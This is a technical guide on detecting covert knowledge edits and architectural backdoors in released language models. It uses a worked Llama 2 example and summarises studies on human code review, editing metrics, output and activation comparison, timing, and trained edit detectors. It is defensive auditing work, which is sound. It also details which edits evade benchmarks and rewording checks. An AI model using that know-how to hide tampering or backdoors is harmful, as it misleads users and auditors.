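Suppose a release of Llama 2 7B has 292 tensors instead of 291. All the base tensors match. The extra tensor, "model.layers.27.mlp.side_weight", has the shape of a value matrix, and 64 per cent of its entries equal those of layer 27's value matrix. The configuration has an "auto_map" entry, and the README includes an instruction to set trust_remote_code=True.

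The examiner downloads everything at a fixed commit, then moves it to a virtual machine with no network connection and no passwords or access keys. If the publisher's code tries to download anything else, the download will fail visibly, and the examiner can fetch and inspect that part separately.

In the first test, the examiner loads the release with the standard class, LlamaForCausalLM, by name, so that the publisher's class isn't used. The loading report should contain one row, which lists the extra matrix as unexpected. The examiner then runs a few hundred prompts through this model and the base and compares their next-token scores, which can differ even when the generated text is the same. A nine-token prompt gives 9 × 32,000 = 288,000 scores per model. With the same software, hardware and settings, every score should normally be identical in both models, because they have the same weights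 and run the same code. Anyone who ignores the README and uses the standard class therefore gets the unedited model.

For the second test, the examiner follows the README. The row about the unexpected matrix disappears, because the publisher's class has a place for it. Suppose that the scores for unrelated prompts are still identical, but "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" now continues with "Keir Starmer" instead of "Boris Johnson". The publisher's code clearly changes this answer, though not necessarily by means of the extra matrix. (If the scores differed slightly for every prompt, the likeliest cause would be that the new class does the same arithmetic in a different order.)

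In a third test, the examiner replaces the extra matrix with an exact copy of layer 27's value matrix. If the extra matrix is a WISE side memory, this makes the routing score zero for every prompt, so a router with a positive threshold never selects it. If the answer goes back to "Boris Johnson", the extra matrix was changing the answer. If the answer is still "Keir Starmer", the cause is somewhere else, perhaps a sentence in the Python code.

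If the second test shows no differences, the examiner would next check the log of operations. If the publisher's class never uses the matrix, and the code contains no condition under which it would, the matrix is inert. If the class does use it, the examiner can rank candidate prompts by routing score and test the highest-scoring ones. The matrix's status stays undecided until one of them changes the output.

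This example is invented because no known public release appears to include a GRACE, WISE or SERAC edit. That is weak evidence that such releases are rare, since few people have had a reason to look for them. Nobody has therefore tested this procedure on a real case, but an examiner can practise on a small model edited for the purpose.

### How well people spot suspicious architecture

Reading unfamiliar model code is harder than it sounds. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this with 11 people from a university computer science department, including five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. Participants had two minutes to look at the code of each image classifier. Some classifiers contained a planted component that reacted to a hidden trigger, and participants knew this was possible.

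Participants found the component in 37 per cent of viewings of tampered models. Adding up the results for the six architectures gives 11 successes in 30 viewings, although the total printed in the paper is 10. Elsewhere the paper gives "10 out of 55 cases", but the 55 include 25 viewings of clean models. Participants found the component in four of five viewings of EfficientNetV2 but in only one of eight viewings of GoogLeNet, and they missed it in the single viewing of AlexNet.

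Participants also raised false alarms in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean models. They most often suspected standard code that downloads pretrained weights, followed by a routine that rescales images with fixed numbers. Earlier in the study, before the researchers had mentioned planted components, participants chose between pairs of models and preferred the tampered one in 33 per cent of comparisons. They based their choices mostly on familiarity, simplicity and coding style.

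Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal because the sample was small. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) write in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that planted components are even harder to detect in models that handle both images and text, which combine several modules.

An examiner might not do as badly as Langford and colleagues' participants, who had to judge each file by itself. An examiner often has a reference copy, and comparing the file line by line with the official code leaves only the changed lines to read. In the 2024 study, the smallest working versions of the planted components added a median of nine lines, which are much easier to spot in a list of differences than in a thousand-line file. The examiner should also search for letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, since two variables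 whose names look the same may be different. The participants' code editor marked such letters, but participants could still miss them.

If there's no reference copy, for example because the publisher designed a new architecture, a language model can provide a second reading. Langford and colleagues found that even the language models available in early 2024 were better than the study's participants at detecting the planted components. Visual tools can help too. Netron displays the operations in a graph, but torchviz, according to the same study, displays only components with parameters, so it can miss a comparison or a switch.

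Briglia and colleagues propose an audit that examines the model's activations as well as its code. It's hard to say how well automatic scanners would detect knowledge edits. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* points out that the main public benchmarks consist mostly of models with poisoned training data. Even the best detectors in TrojAI, a US government evaluation programme, have had little testing on components added to the architecture.

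## Testing for edits by running the model

An examiner can't always tell from the files whether someone has edited a model. The folder may lack the program that uses a memory store, or a provider may offer only a web interface. The examiner can still question the model and look for edited answers. The chance of finding one depends largely on the knowledge editor, and the scores researchers use to compare editors give a first estimate of that chance.

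### Reliability, generalization and locality

Wang and colleagues calculate reliability, generalization and locality for a series of $T$ edits as

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x_t) = y_t\big], \quad \text{Gen} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x'_t) = y_t\big], \quad \text{Loc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(u_t) = f_0(u_t)\big]$$

where $f_0$ is the original model and $f_T$ is the model after all $T$ edits. For each edit, $x_t$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the new answer, $x'_t$ a rewording of the prompt and $u_t$ an unrelated question. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Locality compares two models' answers and ignores whether they are correct, so an examiner with the base model can measure it without knowing a single edit.

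In a test of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B using questions from the zsRE dataset, GRACE and WISE both scored 1.00 for locality. GRACE scored 0.08 for generalization, compared with 0.72 for WISE.

Both edited models had a locality of 1.00, meaning they still gave the original answers to unrelated questions. General benchmarks consist almost entirely of such questions, so both models would get normal scores. If one of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concerned the edited fact, the score would change by only 0.01 percentage points.

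A WISE model usually still gives the edited answer when the question is reworded, but a GRACE model seldom does. GRACE applies an edit only if the reworded question produces an activation within a key's deferral radius. Its generalization was 0.15 after 100 edits and 0.03 after 3,000. Wang and colleagues suspect that distances between token activations are a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

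### Repeats on newer models

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) repeated the comparison on several newer models, again with zsRE. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality, in that order, and its first row is the 2024 result.

| Model | Edits | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 0.99 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.54 / 0.99 |
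| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.58 / 0.60 |
| SEA-LION 32B | 1,000 | 0.43 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.63 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,000 | 0.61 / 0.01 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.08 |

GRACE's pattern hardly changes from model to model, but WISE's varies. On Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS, WISE altered many unrelated answers, and a general benchmark might well detect those changes. Fang and colleagues were promoting their own editor, so they may not have tuned WISE as carefully as its inventors did.

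Scores are lower in other tests. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), GRACE scores no higher than 0.72 and WISE no higher than 0.52 on any of the three measures with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that the reliability and generalization of both editors fell below 5 per cent under conditions closer to ordinary use.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of the answer as the model predicts each next token. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* removed such aids, which users don't have, performance on zsRE fell from about 96 per cent to 43.8 per cent. Fang and colleagues let the model write freely but kept the cut-off, and GRACE's reliability on Llama 3.1 8B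 was still 0.99. An edited model may therefore begin with "Keir Starmer" and then ramble or contradict itself, so the examiner should pay most attention to the first few tokens of an answer.

The scores may also include credit for partly correct answers. Fang and colleagues count the share of the answer's tokens that the model gets right. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.36 on zsRE for unedited Llama 2 7B. GRACE's generalization score after a single edit is also 0.36, so it may reflect only what the base model already got right. Liu and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule and measured 0.00 on zsRE for three unedited models.

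If the figures are comparable, GRACE's score of 0.08 after 1,000 edits is surprisingly low, because it should have stayed near 0.36 if the rewordings had triggered no entries. Some rewordings probably triggered the wrong entry. Such errors would help an examiner who compares the release with its base, since a wrong replacement is as visible as the intended one.

### How many rewordings to try

Suppose the examiner suspects a particular fact but doesn't know the wording of the edit. If each rewording triggers the edit with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ rewordings does so is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the examiner needs

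$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Rounded up, this gives 36 rewordings for GRACE, whose generalization is 0.08, and three for WISE, whose generalization is 0.72. GRACE is harder to find in the newer results, where a rate of 0.05 requires 59 rewordings and a rate of 0.02 requires 149. Four are enough for WISE on the two Llama 3 models.

These numbers are probably too low, because rewordings of one question are not independent. They share a subject and often most of their words, and they all test the same codebook entry. If that entry has a small radius, or its key comes from an unusually worded prompt, nearly every rewording will miss it.

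Variation between entries can greatly increase the number of rewordings needed. Suppose that half of GRACE entries respond to 15 per cent of rewordings and the other half to 1 per cent. The average is still 8 per cent, but 36 rewordings would detect only 65 per cent of edits, and the examiner would need 230 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an edit. If some entries respond to no rewording at all, the examiner may never reach 95 per cent. The examiner should therefore vary the type of prompt as well as the wording, using questions, unfinished statements, different ways of naming the subject, and versions with and without the chat template.

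The calculation also assumes that the examiner already suspects the right fact. Searching 10,000 facts with 36 rewordings each takes 360,000 prompts, which is feasible on the examiner's own GPU but expensive through a paid interface.

GRACE's low rate comes from its matching rule, and other codebooks can do much better. HoReN, an editor by Fang and colleagues, also stores keys and values beside one layer, but it compares only the directions of activations, not their lengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33. HoReN also moves the incoming activation slightly towards the keys it most resembles before choosing one, which raised generalization to 0.93. At that rate, two rewordings would be enough if they were independent.

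### Comparing outputs with the base model

An examiner who looks only for a guessed answer can miss other changes. It is better to run every prompt through both the release and the verified base and measure how much the next-token probabilities differ. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(x) = \sum_{t} p_{\text{base}}(t \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(t \mid x)}{p_{\text{release}}(t \mid x)}$$

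where the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. $D$ is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the base gives "Boris" a probability of 0.70 and "Keir" 0.05 after the prime minister prompt, while the release gives them 0.02 and 0.90. If the remaining tokens are treated as one, $D$ is about 2.6.

With GRACE or WISE, the results should form two groups. For prompts outside an edit's scope, the release runs the original layer, so $D$ should be zero on the same hardware and software. For prompts within the scope, the release uses the stored material instead, and $D$ jumps. Fine-tuning, by contrast, normally shifts the probabilities a little on nearly every prompt.

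A provider's server will rarely match the examiner's machine exactly. It may use quantized weights, different arithmetic or a hidden system message, any of which can cause differences on every prompt. The examiner can measure the usual size of $D$ on a few thousand ordinary questions, then look for prompts where $D$ is far larger. If $D$ is 2.6 for the question about Britain's prime minister and 0.02 for the same question about other countries, general differences between the two systems are unlikely to explain the larger value.

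Some interfaces return the ten most probable tokens with their probabilities, which is enough for a rough comparison. If an interface returns only text, the examiner can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. About 400 answers are enough to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within 0.05, so this method is practical for a short list of suspicious questions.

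Questions that share a subject with a possible edit are also worth including. HoReN's locality was 0.99 on zsRE, but it fell to between 0.63 and 0.68 when Fang and colleagues used questions that shared a subject with an edited fact and should have been unaffected. About a third of those answers had changed. A broad set of questions about British politics could therefore reveal a HoReN edit that changed who the model names as prime minister, even if the set doesn't include that question. It's unclear whether GRACE edits also change answers to related questions.

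### Locating the change in one layer

An examiner without all the files may still be able to record activations, for example during a supervised audit on the provider's machines. The release's activations should match the base model's exactly up to the edited layer and differ from there on. For a GRACE edit in layer 27, layers 0 to 26 match for every prompt. A prompt that triggers an entry causes a sudden difference at layer 27, and later layers also differ because they receive the altered output.

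The examiner can also use the first difference to check for a GRACE entry and recover its stored value. Two rewordings of a prompt normally produce different outputs at every layer. If both trigger the same GRACE entry, however, the edited matrix's outputs at the last prompt token are identical, which would hardly ever happen by chance in an ordinary layer. That shared output is the stored value, so the examiner can recover it without seeing the codebook.

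Other editors would leave different patterns, which follow from their formulas:

| Addition | Unrelated prompt | At the first matrix that differs |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | no difference | the same output for every prompt that triggers one entry |
| HoReN, with stored vectors | no difference | the base's output plus the same vector each time |
| WISE | no difference | a change that varies with the prompt |
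| LoRA of rank 8 | usually a small difference | changes that combine at most eight vectors |
| One added neuron | little or no difference | multiples of a single vector |
| Fixed sentence in the prompt | usually a small difference | differences from the first layer onward |

The examiner can easily test for the low-rank pattern by collecting the differences for 20 prompts and checking whether linear combinations of eight vectors can reproduce them all, apart from rounding errors. This test works only at the first adapted matrix, because the inputs to later matrices have already changed. SERAC doesn't appear in the table because a different model answers the in-scope questions, so there are no matching activations to compare.

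### Running time

Added components take time to run. Wang and colleagues found that WISE-Merge, the version with one side memory, slowed Llama 2 7B by about 3 per cent, however many edits it contained. WISE-Retrieve, which has several side memories, slowed it by about 7 per cent after 3,000 edits. They measured each setting ten times.

A delay of this size is weak evidence even on the examiner's own machine. If the time for a single run varies by 10 per cent, the examiner needs about 200 runs of each model to clearly distinguish a 3 per cent delay from chance. A new driver or library version could easily change the run time by more than that. Over the internet, network delays and other users' requests would normally hide the delay completely.

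SERAC's delay is easier to see. On Llama 3, Liu and colleagues measured 0.81 seconds per prompt for SERAC and 0.32 seconds for their own editor, which changes the weights and adds nothing for the model to run. On GPT-2 XL, SERAC took 0.32 seconds and their editor took 0.07 seconds.

SERAC can also be faster than its base model, because a small model answers the questions in scope. Comparing prompts within one release may therefore be more informative. If questions about one politician consistently get answers in a third of the usual time, a smaller model or a cache of saved answers may be producing them. The examiner has to compare answers of equal length, since each additional token takes time.

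### Detectors trained on edited facts

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained classifiers to detect from a model's behaviour whether a fact comes from an edit. They tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which change the base weights. ROME and MEMIT locate the weights that appear to hold a fact and change those. MEND and MALMEN are meta-learning editors, which train a separate network to calculate the changes.

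The researchers made 1,000 edits in each setting and kept those that also worked with a reworded prompt. For every fact, they recorded the last layer's activation at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple decision trees, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives the F1 scores on GPT-J. F1 combines precision (the share of facts flagged as edited that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that were flagged).

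| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

When trained on the unedited model as a control, the same classifier scored close to 50, as expected from guessing. The probabilities alone often worked nearly as well as the probabilities and activations together, and sometimes better. For MEND on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, for example, removing the activations raised F1 from 53.6 to 73.0.

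The classifier also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the models it was trained on. For ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95 per cent on the tuned version and 96.6 on the original. This is useful because an examiner normally can't get known edits from a suspicious release to train on, but can make some in its base model. Transfer between datasets was less dependable, and a classifier trained on MALMEN's zsRE edits scored 25.9 on CounterFact with GPT-J and 6.8 with GPT-2 XL.

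A classifier that scored well on these tests would still raise many false alarms in a real search, because half the facts in the test sets were edited, whereas a real release may contain few edits. For MEMIT on GPT-J with zsRE, the precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12.6 per cent of unedited facts. If a release contained ten edits among 10,000 facts, the classifier would flag about nine of the edits and 1,260 unedited facts. The flagged facts would be a shortlist to compare with the base model.

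*Has this Fact been Edited?* excludes GRACE, SERAC and MELO because a user can undo their edits by removing the external modules. That assumes the user has found the modules and can remove them, which isn't the case with a web interface. The paper's classifier might still work on such edits, since GRACE and WISE also train until the new answer becomes probable. An examiner could make some GRACE edits in the base model and train a classifier on them. This classifier could recognise an edit only when the prompt triggered it, so it could still miss edits when prompts are reworded.

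Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits make models unusually confident. They tested only ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The original GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent, and after ROME's edits it gave the new answers 86.6 per cent. The effect was much weaker on Llama 3.2, where the average probability rose from about 0.0025 per cent to 0.02 per cent. A confidence threshold chosen to detect edits on GPT-2 XL would therefore be useless for Llama.

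Their main result is a way to reverse such edits. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero, then tested it on facts not used in training. Zeroing 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the entries made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of the test edits, depending on the model and editor.

The mask removes changes from an edited base matrix, so it has nothing to remove after a GRACE or WISE edit. The researchers also calculated how much each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks contributed to the answer's score, and this analysis could still be useful for those editors. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers then reinforced the new answer. An examiner could look for a similar jump in a GRACE release, though the size of the later effects might be quite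 different.

### Detecting text hidden in the prompt

The same group also tested a detector on in-context edits, one kind of weight-preserving edit, in *How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). In these edits, somebody adds a false fact and some demonstrations before the user's question. A provider could do this on its server without the user seeing the full prompt.

Their detector is a logistic regression that uses only the ten highest next-token probabilities. They trained it on 2,000 prompts, half of them with added editing text, and tested it on another 2,000. F1 was 86.5 per cent on GPT-2 XL, 82.8 on GPT-J and 83.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. The unedited prompts contained only the question, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise any extra text. A harmless system message or a retrieved document might also trigger it. A fairer test for a real service would include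 unedited prompts with ordinary added text about as long as the editing text.

After an edit, the original answer often ranks just below the new one. In GPT-J, more than 60 per cent of the original top answers were still among the ten most probable tokens. If the interface shows these tokens, the examiner can look for the base model's answer among them.

Youssef and colleagues also trained "reversal tokens", which go between the hidden text and the question and make the model ignore what came before. The best of these restored the original answer for more than 80 per cent of edits in several models. They are artificial vectors outside the normal vocabulary, so using them requires direct access to the model's inputs. The researchers also searched for ordinary tokens with the same effect, which a user could type at the start of a question. If such a token restores the base model's answer when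 used through the provider's interface, but doesn't change the answer when the base model is run directly, the provider is probably adding text that affects the answer.
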